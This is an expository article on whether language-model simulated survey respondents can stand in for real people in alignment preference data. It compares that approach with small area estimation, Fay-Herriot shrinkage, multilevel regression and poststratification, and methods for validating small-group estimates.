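# When Simulated People Can Stand In for Real Ones in AI Alignment Feedback

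## What simulated populations are and why alignment researchers want them

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer questions as a described person, such as a retired teacher in rural Ohio. A large set of them is a simulated panel, or simulated population. The method comes from survey research. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, named it silicon sampling and used it to study American political opinion with GPT-3, an early large language model. Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, placed it in a wider class of models that approximate characteristics of a human group "to some useful degree". This class, which they call subpopulation representative models, includes models trained further on one party's tweets as well as models that are only given a description. Simmons and Hare also describe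 a precursor from 1960, when the Kennedy campaign used a "People Machine" that sorted American voters into 480 types and simulated the election under different campaign choices, such as Kennedy talking more about his Catholicism.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. Alignment researchers became interested in simulated populations because their methods need a large number of human judgements, and those judgements tend to come from a small and unusual set of people.

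### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements of which of its outputs are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers to the same prompt and use those choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

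The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. The formula has no term for who is judging, so each answer has the same score for every reader.

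Direct methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. Either way, preference learning is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes it as the stage that mostly shapes style and preferences too subtle to quantify. People are likely to differ on these.

### Who is missing from the data

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the main public preference datasets. One widely used set, HH, holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators. Even in a perfectly representative sample of 115 people, a group making up 2% of the population would have about two members. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models tuned with RLHF moved toward the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people, and reflected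 those of older and religious adults less.

Recruiting a wider range of raters only partly helps, because training then pools everyone's preferences. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, built a small demonstration with 60 programmed raters, 20 each favouring short, long and technical answers. A single reward model agreed with the best-served group 56% of the time and with the other two about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The paper calls the best-served group the majority, but the three groups were the same size. The result is therefore better evidence that one score cannot serve conflicting tastes than that small groups lose because they are small.

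Annotators are also limited by the answers they can choose from. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the value preferences of only 41% of the people. In 60–80% of cases, four answers drawn from one model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. People who would have wanted such an answer could not pick it. A simulated panel does not fix this if its members choose among the same answers.

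### What pluralistic alignment asks for

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems reflect the differing values of many groups or individuals instead of one average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people would want a religious reply while others would want a secular one. Under Overton pluralism, the system covers the range of replies that people support. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully gives the religious reply when the stated perspective calls for it. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each kind of reply as often as the population would choose it.

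None of these can be tested until someone specifies the population. An estimate's target quantity is the exact fact about real people it is meant to give, such as the share of American women over 70 who prefer the religious reply. "Women over 70" is a cell, a group defined by a combination of traits. The topline is the result for the whole population, which is the average of the cells' results weighted by cell size.

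A simulated population can have a correct topline even when its figures for individual groups are badly wrong. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures is off by 60 points for each group, but its topline of 50% is exactly right. A good topline is therefore weak evidence that a model is suitable for pluralistic alignment, which depends on getting the groups right.

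Dividing a survey sample into cells also leaves few people in each. Two sexes, six age bands, five levels of education and four regions make 240 cells, so a survey of 1,000 people has about four respondents per cell on average. Simmons and Hare call this the sparse cell problem. Simulation is attractive here because a language model will answer as someone from any cell, as often as asked. In *Random Silicon Sampling*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated 5,441 simulated responses in an hour for $0.70.

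### How a simulated panel is made

Suppose a researcher wants the target quantity just mentioned, the share of American women over 70 who prefer the religious reply.

1. **Profile.** She takes a profile from a census or survey: a woman of 74 in Ohio who finished high school and attends church weekly.
2. **Prompt.** She turns the profile into text, often in the first person: "I am 74 years old. I am a woman. I attend church every week."
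3. **Question.** She adds the grieving user's message and the two replies, and asks which is better.
4. **Repeated sampling.** She runs the prompt again, and runs the same question with the profiles of several hundred other women over 70.
5. **Aggregation.** She counts the answers. If 312 out of 400 favour the religious reply, her estimate is 78%.

Much of the argument for the method depends on how the profiles are chosen. A model's training text does not represent the electorate, so neither do the opinions the model gives without a profile. Argyle and colleagues made one simulated subject for each real participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The survey then supplies the right mix of people, and the model has to supply only the opinions that go with each description. Using survey profiles does not guarantee that the model can do this, and the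 researchers call the degree to which it can "algorithmic fidelity".

Sun and colleagues avoided the need for individual records by drawing each trait separately from the group's overall figures. This is more practical but loses the information about which traits go together. Ready-made profiles carry a different risk, which is that the set as a whole may not match the real population. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had a model answer a personality questionnaire as personas from six published sets, and the results for all six differed substantially from those of a million real people. Wu and Bodhwani point out that writing many different personas does not show how common such people are.

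*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the remaining choices: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail, and how answer scales are presented.

Repeated sampling assumes that each call to the model is a fresh draw from the range of answers a person matching the persona might give. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used GPT-4o to put the same question to the same persona 50 times, and for 57% of persona–question pairs the answer never changed. When they instead asked the model, in a single call, to state how the population's answers would divide, the error fell from 46% to a still large 22%, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey. *The conditional superiority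 of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which tests a quicker and a slower way of building panels with the newer GPT-5.4, likewise finds that the quicker way is at least as good, but that both produce results meaningfully different from the human sample.

### Why more simulated answers do not remove bias

An estimate can miss its target for two reasons. Sampling error is the luck of the draw: a different 400 people would have given a slightly different percentage. Bias is an error that stays in the same direction however often one repeats the exercise. For a percentage, the expected squared error is the sum of the two parts:

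expected squared error = bias² + p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the share the method tends toward and n is the number of independent answers. Raising n shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates the consequence with a true share of 40% and a simulation that tends toward 60%. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true share. From about 18 answers on, it narrows around 60% and excludes the true share, and each further answer makes the wrong figure look more certain. By the formula, the simulation's typical error can never fall below 20 points, which is the typical error of a random sample of six real people.

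The results of Sun and colleagues show both parts. They simulated the 2020 presidential vote ten times with GPT-3.5, and Biden's share averaged 57.4%, with a standard deviation of about half a point, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents. That stability can make the panel look more reliable than it is. On same-sex marriage, 96% of the simulated Black respondents approved, compared with 57% of the real ones, and extra runs would not close that 39-point gap.

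Surveys of real people are also biased, because those who answer differ from those who don't. Simmons and Hare note that response rates to telephone polls routinely fall below 10%. A problem specific to simulations is that researchers can measure the size of a simulation's bias only by comparing its answers with real ones.

### Four uses that need different evidence

There are larger proposals, such as alignment researcher Jan Leike's proposal to simulate public deliberation, but most work uses simulated people in one of four more modest ways.

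**Estimating a group's distribution of opinion.** Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, generate a varied pool of simulated agents and then weight them so that their combined answers match published survey results. No agent has to resemble a particular person, because only the weighted total has to be right. The system costs about $0.80 per survey and improved on plain prompting by 41%. The proper test is to compare the weighted answers with real answers to questions not used to set the weights. For a claim about a small group, the comparison has to be made within that group.

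**Labelling training comparisons.** This use requires a simulator to predict individual choices, not just their distribution across a group. If 60% of a group prefers answer A, a simulator that picks A at random 60% of the time matches the group's distribution but agrees with a member's choice only 52% of the time on average. Simulators also predict some people's choices less accurately than others', so Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, allocate a limited number of human labels to where they help most. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, they closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive quality between training on simulated labels alone and training on true ones. However, the "human" labels in that training test were synthetic, so the result supports the allocation method more than the simulators.

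In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated interactions with 1,000 personas to train an assistant that offers help unprompted. They then tested it with 34 real users, who reported more satisfaction and trust over successive sessions. Some of that gain came from the assistant adapting to those users' own feedback.

**Judging finished models.** The aim here is to predict which system real people would prefer, so simulated verdicts have to be checked against real people's verdicts on the same systems. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which of two answers better expressed a named value, such as traditional values, and its decisions matched hand-made labels 80–91% of the time. But recognising a traditional answer is easier than predicting whether a particular traditional person would like it. The PRISM-X experiments come closer to testing this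 because they use simulated people as the judges.

**Piloting a study before recruiting people.** Argyle and colleagues suggested that researchers explore hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for human subjects, and companies have taken this up. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a system that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive, which turns a model's free-text reactions into ratings of product ideas. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, it reproduced people's ranking of the ideas about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own. Piloting can tolerate more error than the other uses because real respondents can later overturn a wrong result, unless the pilot has already eliminated the idea they would have tested.

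It is still unclear for which of these uses current simulations come close enough to the target quantity, especially in the small groups whose absence prompted this work. It is also unclear how many real people are needed to find out.

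## How statisticians estimate the views of groups with few respondents

Government statisticians faced the sparse cell problem decades before language models could be used to fill empty cells. Their methods, called small area estimation, produce figures for places or groups with few or no respondents. Pfeffermann (2013), in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, notes that the name is somewhat confusing, because "small" refers to the sample and the "area" can also be a demographic group. For example, women over 70 are a small area if a survey reached only 40 of them. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, report that the US Census Bureau's small-area poverty figures guided the allocation of more than $14 billion in 2013.

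### The direct estimate and its error

A direct estimate for a group uses only that group's own respondents. Suppose that 24 of the 40 women prefer the religious reply to the grieving user. The direct estimate is 60%, and if the 40 are a random sample of a large group, its sampling variance is

p(1 − p)/n = 0.6 × 0.4 / 40 = 0.006

The square root of 0.006 is about 0.077, so the typical error is nearly 8 points. A 95% interval therefore runs from 45% to 75%, which is too wide for the survey to show whether most women over 70 want the religious reply.

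A direct estimate from a random sample is unbiased. Statisticians can also work out its likely error from the sampling design, without any theory of what opinion depends on, which is why Kawano and colleagues can treat the sampling variance as known. But halving the error takes four times as many respondents, and even 40 people in each of the 240 cells described earlier would require surveying 9,600 people.

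### Partial pooling

The survey also reached people in other groups, and their answers say something about women over 70. Suppose a regression across all the groups, using traits such as average education, predicts that 45% of women over 70 prefer the religious reply. There are now two estimates, 60% and 45%, and the question is how to combine them. The standard answer comes from a model that Fay and Herriot published in 1979:

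direct estimate = true value + sampling error

true value = model prediction + the group's own departure

D is the variance of the sampling error, and A, the between-group variance, is the variance of the groups' departures from their predictions. If the predictors are useful, groups differ less from their predictions than from one another. Suppose A is 0.004, so a typical group is about 6 percentage points away from its prediction.

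Now take a weighted average, with weight w on the direct estimate and 1 − w on the prediction. If the two errors are independent, its expected squared error is

w²D + (1 − w)²A

A larger w lets in more sampling error and less prediction error. The total is smallest where wD = (1 − w)A, and solving for w gives the weight that statisticians usually write as γ:

γ = A / (A + D)

estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × model prediction

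In the example, γ is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.006) = 0.4, and the estimate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%. This kind of weighted averaging is called partial pooling. The expected squared error falls to 0.0024, which means a typical error of about 5 percentage points, compared with nearly 8 for the direct estimate and 6 for the prediction. A direct estimate would need 100 respondents to match that, so adding the prediction reduces the error about as much as surveying 60 more people would.

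The weight changes with the size of the sample. If 60% of the group's respondents favour the religious reply in each case, the result is:

| Respondents in the group | Sampling variance | γ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.14 | 47% |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.40 | 51% |
| 400 | 0.0006 | 0.87 | 58% |

Statisticians also call this shrinkage. According to *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), early versions shrank a county's average toward the average for its state. Fay and Herriot shrank it toward a regression prediction, which can differ from county to county.

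Nobody observes the true values, so the statistician estimates the between-group variance, A, by comparing predictions with direct estimates across many groups. If the average squared gap is 0.010 and sampling error accounts for 0.006 of that, A is the remaining 0.004. She therefore needs real respondents in many groups even when she has a good prediction, because she uses their answers to determine how much weight to give the prediction.

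Fay described the first large application in *Synthetic Estimates for Small Areas* (Steinberg, 1979), the proceedings of a US government workshop. The Census Bureau wanted to estimate income per head for places with fewer than 1,000 people, but the 1970 census had collected income from only a sample of households. Fay and Herriot predicted each place's income from its county's, along with housing values and tax returns where available, and then shrank the place's own sample estimate toward that prediction. In 1973 the bureau took complete censuses in a random selection of places. In the 17 with fewer than 500 people, the average error was 28.6% for estimates based on the place's own sample, 31.6% for those based on the county figure, and 22.0% for the shrunken estimates. The shrunken estimates were the most accurate, as expected in theory, but this result comes from only 17 places. The comparison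 is also less clear because the bureau had updated all three sets of estimates to 1972 with a common factor.

Pooling biases the estimates for unusual groups. Suppose the true share among women over 70 is 62%. Over repeated surveys of 40 women, the pooled estimates would average about 52%, ten points too low, because 60% of the weight stays on a prediction that is wrong for them. Pfeffermann notes that the estimator is unbiased only when averaged over the groups' departures from their predictions, and is biased for a group whose departure is held fixed. This is a problem for pluralistic alignment, where the groups of most interest often differ from what their demographics suggest. Fay and Herriot limited the bias by keeping every final estimate within one standard error of the direct one. In the example, their rule would raise the pooled estimate from 51% to just over 52%.

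The method also fails when a group has very few respondents. If all four people in a cell prefer the religious reply, the usual formula gives a sampling variance of zero, so γ becomes 1 and the four answers are treated as a full census. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) describes a survey in which the variance formula gave no result, or one at or near zero, for 12 of 300 areas. The remedy was to give each of the 12 an invented "phantom" cluster of respondents with the same rate as the surrounding region. A more general remedy is to model individual answers instead of group averages.

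### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Statisticians can estimate the views of groups with few respondents using multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Gelman and Little (1997), in *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, combined the models of small area estimation with poststratification, an older survey method that divides the population into categories, estimates opinion in each, and weights each estimate by the category's share of the population. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied MRP to American pre-election polls from 1988 and 1992. It matched the actual state results better than the models political scientists more commonly used. They expected MRP to be used mainly to estimate state opinion on issues, rather than to forecast elections.

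Kastellec, Lax and Phillips (2019), in *Estimating State Public Opinion With Multi-Level Regression and Poststratification using R*, work through an example on same-sex marriage. They pooled five national polls from 2004, with 6,341 respondents in the final model. Six combinations of race and sex, four age bands, four education levels and 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.) make 4,896 cells. That leaves an average of about 1.3 respondents per cell, too few for direct estimates of the cells to be useful.

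**Regression.** The analyst first fits a model of each respondent's answer:

P(support) = logit⁻¹(β₀ + α_race,sex + α_age + α_education + α_age×education + α_state + α_poll)

Here logit⁻¹ is the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each α is an adjustment for one category, such as people aged 65 and over. The model assumes that the adjustments for a trait follow a normal distribution around zero, with a variance that the analyst estimates from the data:

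α_age ~ N(0, σ²_age)

The partial pooling happens in this line. An adjustment stays close to zero if its category has few respondents, or if the categories of that trait differ little in general. Kastellec and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 0.55 for age and only 0.04 for states. Around 50% support, a shift of 0.55 moves the probability by about 13 points and a shift of 0.04 by one point. States hardly differed because the model had already accounted for most of what distinguishes them, through their region, their share of evangelical Protestants and Mormons, and their Democratic vote:

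α_state ~ N(α_region + β₁ × religious share + β₂ × Democratic share, σ²_state)

To predict the views of people in each cell, the analyst then adds up the relevant adjustments, even for cells that no respondent came from. None of the polls had reached anyone in Alaska or Hawaii, so Kastellec and colleagues set the state adjustment for both to zero and let region, religion and past vote determine the prediction.

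**Weighting.** Finally, the analyst averages the cells' predictions, counting each cell by its population. Amaliah (2022), in *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives the formula for any group S made up of whole cells:

θ_S = Σ N_j θ_j / Σ N_j

where N_j is the number of people in cell j and θ_j is the predicted share.

The table below applies this to the 40 women over 70, with invented figures.

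| Cell | Respondents preferring the religious reply | Model prediction | Population (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, South | 5 of 6 | 65% | 5 |
| No degree, elsewhere | 6 of 10 | 57% | 7 |
| Degree, South | 6 of 9 | 50% | 2 |
| Degree, elsewhere | 7 of 15 | 42% | 4 |

Pooling has made the estimates for the cells more stable, but averaging the predictions over the 40 respondents still gives 51%. Of those respondents, 24 have degrees, compared with only a third of the population. Weighting the predictions by population corrects for this and gives 9.92 million out of 18 million, or 55%.

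The plain version of the model treats age bands as if they had no order. If few women over 70 answered, it pulls their adjustment toward the average for all ages, although people in their sixties are probably a better guide. A structured prior builds that kind of knowledge into the model. (In Bayesian statistics a prior is what the model assumes before it meets the data.) An autoregressive prior, for example, links each band to the one below it:

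α_k = ρ × α_(k−1) + noise

With ρ close to 1, neighbouring bands get similar adjustments. *Multilevel Regression with Poststratification for the National Level Viber/Street Poll* (Zahorski, 2020) used this structure for age and education in an unofficial poll on the 2020 presidential election in Belarus. It also used a spatial prior to link bordering regions among the country's seven. The choice of prior matters most for categories with few respondents, because the data largely determine the adjustment when there are many.

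### What MRP assumes

The method works only if the people who answered in each cell resemble those who did not. If religious women in the South hang up on pollsters more often than their secular neighbours, the cell's figure will be too low, and multiplying it by an accurate census count won't correct it. The Belarusian poll depended heavily on this assumption because nearly 45,000 of its answers came through the messaging app Viber and about 1,150 from interviews in the street. The interviewers asked people which messaging services they used, which gave the researchers some evidence of how Viber users differed from everyone else. The researchers estimated support for the opposition candidate at 75–80%, against an official result of 10%, but nobody can tell how well the adjustment worked without a trustworthy count.

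The predictors also have to be informative. Pfeffermann warns that "even the most elaborated model can be of little help" without them when samples are small. If age, sex and education barely predict who wants a religious reply, MRP returns something close to the national average for every cell. This failure is easy to miss because the estimates look stable and plausible, but tests on questions with known answers can expose it.

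The analyst must also know how many people are in each cell, not just the total for each trait. Kastellec and colleagues explain that a model using race, sex, age and education requires, for instance, the number of African American women aged 18 to 29 with college degrees. Statistical offices often withhold such detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy. The US census does not collect data on religion, so its tables lack the obvious predictor for the grieving user's question.

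*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) reviews the usual ways to estimate what share of people has each combination of traits. Analysts can assume that the traits are independent and multiply their shares. They can take a cross-tabulation from a survey and rescale it until its totals match the census (raking). Or they can fit a model that predicts the missing trait from the known ones. Raking and prediction avoid the independence assumption, but both typically assume that traits are related in every area the same way they are in the national survey.

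Marbach's alternative is to calculate the whole range of MRP estimates that the available tables allow. Suppose 40% of women over 70 attend church weekly and 30% have degrees, but no table gives the overlap. Anything from none of them to 30% could be in both categories. Suppose also that the model predicts these shares for the religious reply:

| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Attends weekly | 80% | 60% |
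| Does not attend weekly | 40% | 20% |

A degree lowers the share by 20 points whether or not the woman attends church, so the estimate for the whole group is exactly 50% however many graduates attend church. If the figure for churchgoing graduates were 80% instead of 60%, the estimate could be anywhere from 50% to 56%. Missing census detail therefore matters to the extent that the effect of one trait depends on another.

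Marbach applied the method to four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons, with party support as the trait missing from the census. The ranges of estimates were narrow compared with the differences between cantons. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate estimates within the ranges had a smaller average squared error than ordinary MRP using the census table alone. However, the model had no interactions between party and the other traits, and the ranges widened substantially when Marbach added some.

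The same problem affects simulated panels. Sun and colleagues drew each trait of their simulated respondents separately, which assumes that the traits are independent. The effects of a persona's traits on a language model's answers need not be additive, so the wrong mix of traits could do more harm than it did in the Swiss example.

### A simulated panel in the same terms

Like MRP, a simulated panel produces a prediction for each cell, and a researcher can weight those predictions by census counts in the same way. The two methods differ in how they produce the predictions.

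| | MRP | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Predictors | Traits found in both the survey and the census | Traits written into the persona |
| Data behind the predictions | Answers to the question, from a survey of known design | Training text of unknown make-up, plus later tuning |
| The group's own respondents | Pull the prediction toward their answers | None |
| Between-group variance | Comes from the survey | No estimate |
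| Sampling error | Follows from the number of respondents | No estimate |
| Weights | Census counts | Census counts or the mix of survey profiles |

The persona's traits act as predictors. Changing "I am 74" to "I am 34" changes the model's answers, much as replacing one age adjustment with another changes the estimate in a regression. But an analyst using MRP can look up the age adjustment, its standard error and the number of people it is based on. With a language model, she can only measure the change in the answers. She can't tell how much of it comes from what women over 70 wrote, and how much from what journalists, novelists or grandchildren wrote about them.

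A language model's training text is very large, but it has no sampling design and mostly no record of who wrote it, so nobody can say who is missing from it or adjust for their absence. Without a list of respondents, nobody can even properly state the assumption that respondents resemble non-respondents within a cell. Most of the text also isn't about the question being studied. An MRP analyst who wants to know what people think of religious replies to grieving users has asked people about exactly that, whereas a language model extrapolates from whatever its training text contained about grief, religion and age.

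Running the simulation many times produces something that looks like a sampling error, about 2 points when 312 of 400 simulated women favour the religious reply. But it doesn't measure how far real women over 70 differ from the model's output, which is the between-group variance. An MRP estimate for a cell without respondents has a wide interval if groups tend to differ from their predictions. A simulated panel looks equally precise for every cell, however little the training text covers it. People who use MRP don't always make good use of its intervals, though. Amaliah reviewed 71 articles and found that their charts seldom showed the uncertainty.

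A researcher can estimate the missing variance, A, with real answers from a number of groups. She treats the simulated figure as the model prediction, takes the average squared gap between it and the direct estimates, and subtracts the sampling variance. If the simulation is typically 20 points off, A is 0.04. With 40 real respondents, γ is then 0.87, so the simulation gets 13% of the weight. If it is typically 5 points off, A is 0.0025 and the simulation gets 71%. Much of the disagreement about simulated respondents is in effect about the size of A, which will differ between kinds of question.

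The Fay–Herriot formula assumes that departures from the predictions average out to zero. Fitting a regression to the survey more or less guarantees this, but nobody has fitted the language model to the survey, so its predictions may be too high for every group. The researcher can correct for this by regressing the direct estimates on the simulated ones before pooling the two, which again requires real answers.

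### The older synthetic estimator

Statisticians have used a method before that takes everything from outside the group. In 1968 the US National Center for Health Statistics published disability figures for every state, drawing on a national survey that was not designed to give results for states. It called them synthetic estimates. Levy, in the Steinberg volume, gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

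synthetic estimate for area a = Σ P_ak × M_k

P_ak is the share of area a's population in class k, and M_k is the national average for that class. Suppose that, nationally, 70% of women over 70 without degrees prefer the religious reply, as do 45% of those with degrees. In a state where 80% of women over 70 have no degree, the synthetic estimate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 45% = 65%. This estimate can be made even if no woman over 70 in that state answered, and in Fay and Herriot's terms, its γ is zero.

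Synthetic estimates were attractive because they were cheap, available for any area, and intuitively reasonable. They were also very stable, because the national averages came from large samples. For almost all the state health figures published for 1969–1971, the standard error was below 5% of the estimate.

The weakness of synthetic estimates was bias. If people in a class differ from one area to the next, the estimate is off by the weighted average of those differences, and a larger national sample does not reduce this bias. Levy writes that the bias "cannot be estimated from the data used to construct" the estimate, so researchers had to check synthetic figures against known ones, such as death rates and unemployment. Levy describes the overall results as "at best equivocal", since the estimates were quite accurate for some variables and inaccurate for others.

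Levy also reports that synthetic estimates varied too little between areas. Most areas have a fairly similar mix of ages, sexes and incomes, so they got similar estimates even where the true values differed, and the estimates often ranked areas badly. Using many more classes hardly changed the results. Levy concluded that for most variables of interest "demographics do not tell most of the story". The same may well apply to personas. If opinion on a question depends mainly on things that demographic traits don't capture, adding income, marital status and occupation to the prompt gives the language model little more useful information. Synthetic estimation has remained unpopular, and *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) attributes this to the possibility of large bias.

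This comparison makes simulated panels look more reliable than they are. The national averages in a synthetic estimate come from real people who answered the question, so they are right for the nation, within sampling error, and the only assumption is that they also hold in the area. The class averages of a simulated panel may be wrong to begin with. For example, the 39-point error on same-sex marriage in Sun and colleagues' study was for Black Americans as a whole. Synthetic estimates were also known to make areas look too much alike, whereas a simulated panel could either understate or exaggerate differences between groups.

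In another respect, comparing simulated people to synthetic estimates understates what the simulations can do. A synthetic estimate uses only a table of class averages, while a language model can respond to the wording of a question, to unusual combinations of traits, and to what people have written about a particular town or church. Some of this may explain differences in opinion that demographics don't. A Korean tournament between simulated panels and MRP is one attempt to find out whether it makes up for the lack of real respondents.

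The usefulness of a synthetic estimate also depended on how accurate the direct estimate was. Gonzalez and Waksberg, whose work Levy summarises, compared synthetic and direct estimates of unemployment in metropolitan areas. The synthetic estimates were more accurate for monthly rates but less accurate for annual ones. Likewise, a simulated panel that is more accurate than a survey of 10 people may be less accurate than a survey of 100.

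By 1977 Schaible, Brock and Schnack were averaging direct and synthetic estimates, with a weight that depended on the number of respondents in each area. For the two health survey variables they tested, the combined estimates had a considerably lower average error than either kind alone. To set the weight, they worked out the sample size at which a direct estimate becomes as accurate as a synthetic one. In the example of the women over 70, that sample size was 60. For a simulated panel, it is unknown until someone asks real people the same question.

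## How small-group estimates are checked before they are relied on

The US Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates, which help allocate billions of dollars, are the main source of yearly income and poverty figures for every state and county. If a program divided a fund in proportion to the estimated number of poor residents, a county whose estimate was 10% too low would lose about a tenth of its money, and the survey would often have too few respondents there to reveal the mistake.

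Small groups need a model because they have few respondents, which also leaves little data for testing the model. The 40 women over 70 gave a direct estimate of 60%, with an interval from 45% to 75%, so model estimates of 47% and 73% would both be consistent with the data. Ranking models by how close they come to the direct estimates doesn't help either, because a model that repeated the direct estimates would get a perfect score. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, call this kind of ranking double-dipping and note that it favours models that follow the noise in the sample.

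Small samples from many groups can show how far off a method is on average, as long as nobody used the same data to fit it. Suppose a survey reaches 40 people in each of 50 groups, and a simulated panel's figures are typically 5 points off the true values. A researcher can estimate the panel's typical error by taking the average squared gap between the panel's figures and the survey's, then subtracting the sampling variance. Her estimate would fall between 3 and 6.5 points in about two surveys out of three. The 2,000 respondents are therefore enough for a rough estimate of the method's average error, but not of its error for any one group.

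### Comparison with a known answer

The most convincing check is to compare the estimates with a census, which gives close to the true value for every group. But Kawano and colleagues point out that census values exist for only a narrow set of variables and go out of date. Election results can also be used where people can trust the official count. Morris (2026), in *Accurate Local-Level Estimation of U.S. Public Opinion*, therefore tests an MRP system on elections, arguing that it should first "recover something true and known".

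Researchers tested MRP by comparing its county estimates with the results of Michigan's 2022 midterm elections. They had surveyed 2,504 people in the state before the vote through SurveyMonkey. The estimates missed the county results on an abortion rights proposition by 7 points on average. In the race for secretary of state, they understated the Democratic share by 4.5 points on average, with county errors ranging from 25 points too low to 11 points too high.

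A method that estimates election results accurately won't necessarily work on other questions, because votes have unusually good predictors. The Michigan model included each county's vote in the 2020 presidential election, and there is no comparable record of what people want an AI system to tell a grieving user. Past elections are also a doubtful test for a language model because its training text may contain the results.

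When the only known figure is national, a researcher can add up the group estimates and compare the total with it, but this checks only the total. Dong and Li warn that estimates can do well in such a comparison and still be badly biased for individual areas. For instance, giving every group the national average would produce a perfect total even if the groups differed widely.

### Forcing estimates to match known totals

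Researchers also use known totals to correct their estimates. A common method, the logit shift, adds the same amount δ to every cell in a county on the logit scale:

new share = logit⁻¹(logit(old share) + δ)

The analyst chooses δ so that the county's cells, weighted by population, add up to the official result. A δ of 0.2 raises a 50% share to 55% and a 90% share to 92%.

The Michigan researchers extended this to questions without an official count. Their reasoning was that if a survey understates the Democratic vote in a county, it probably understates support for abortion rights there too. With one known result, the shift for another question is

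δ_other = ρ × (σ_other / σ_known) × δ_known

Here ρ is the correlation between the two questions' county adjustments, and each σ is the standard deviation of one question's adjustments. The analyst estimates all three from the survey. If ρ is 0.7 and the standard deviations are equal, a shift of 0.2 on the known vote becomes 0.14 on the other question, which raises 50% to 53.5%. Using the governor's race this way reduced the average error on the abortion proposition from 7.0 to 2.8 points, and adding the secretary of state race reduced it to 2.4.

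The correction moves everyone in a county in the same direction. If the survey had understated support only among young people, the shift would make the estimate for older people less accurate. The correction also assumes that opinions are as closely linked in the population as they are among respondents, who tend to be more interested in politics. It does not fix errors that cancel out in the total, such as the two groups' swapped opinions in Wu and Bodhwani's example.

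### Repeated small samples from a large survey

Few opinions have an official count to check estimates against, but some surveys are so large that researchers can treat their respondents as the whole population. They draw a small sample of those respondents, apply MRP, and compare the estimates with the full survey results.

Lax and Phillips (2009), in *How Should We Estimate Public Opinion in The States?*, made the first systematic comparison between MRP and simply averaging each state's own respondents. They used more than 100 surveys on gay rights issues and data from the 1988 presidential election. Both methods worked well under the best conditions, but as samples shrank, the simple averages quickly became less accurate, while the MRP estimates hardly changed in accuracy. They concluded that a national sample of about 1,400 people could produce respectable estimates of state opinion.

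Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, examined whether this was true of other issues. They took 89 policy questions, each with at least 25,000 respondents, and drew 200 samples of 1,500 people for each. They then correlated the MRP estimates for the states with the states' actual averages. The mean correlation for a question ranged from 0.09, which gives almost no information about which states are more in favour, to 0.91. The median was 0.56, and 33 of the 89 questions were below 0.50.

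The correlation averaged 0.81 for 13 questions about abortion, gay rights and stem cell research, and 0.51 for the other questions. Lax and Phillips had therefore tested MRP on one of the subjects where it works best.

Two conditions explained most of the variation: how well state-level predictors, such as past votes, tracked opinion, and how much opinion differed between states relative to differences within them. Buttice and Highton confirmed this by setting both conditions to low or high values in artificial populations. The average correlations were:

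| | Small differences between states | Large differences between states |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state predictors | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Strong state predictors | 0.66 | 0.87 |

How well age, sex, race and education predicted individual answers mattered much less. Adding demographic detail to personas may therefore not reproduce local opinion, though such traits may matter more when the groups themselves are defined by demographics.

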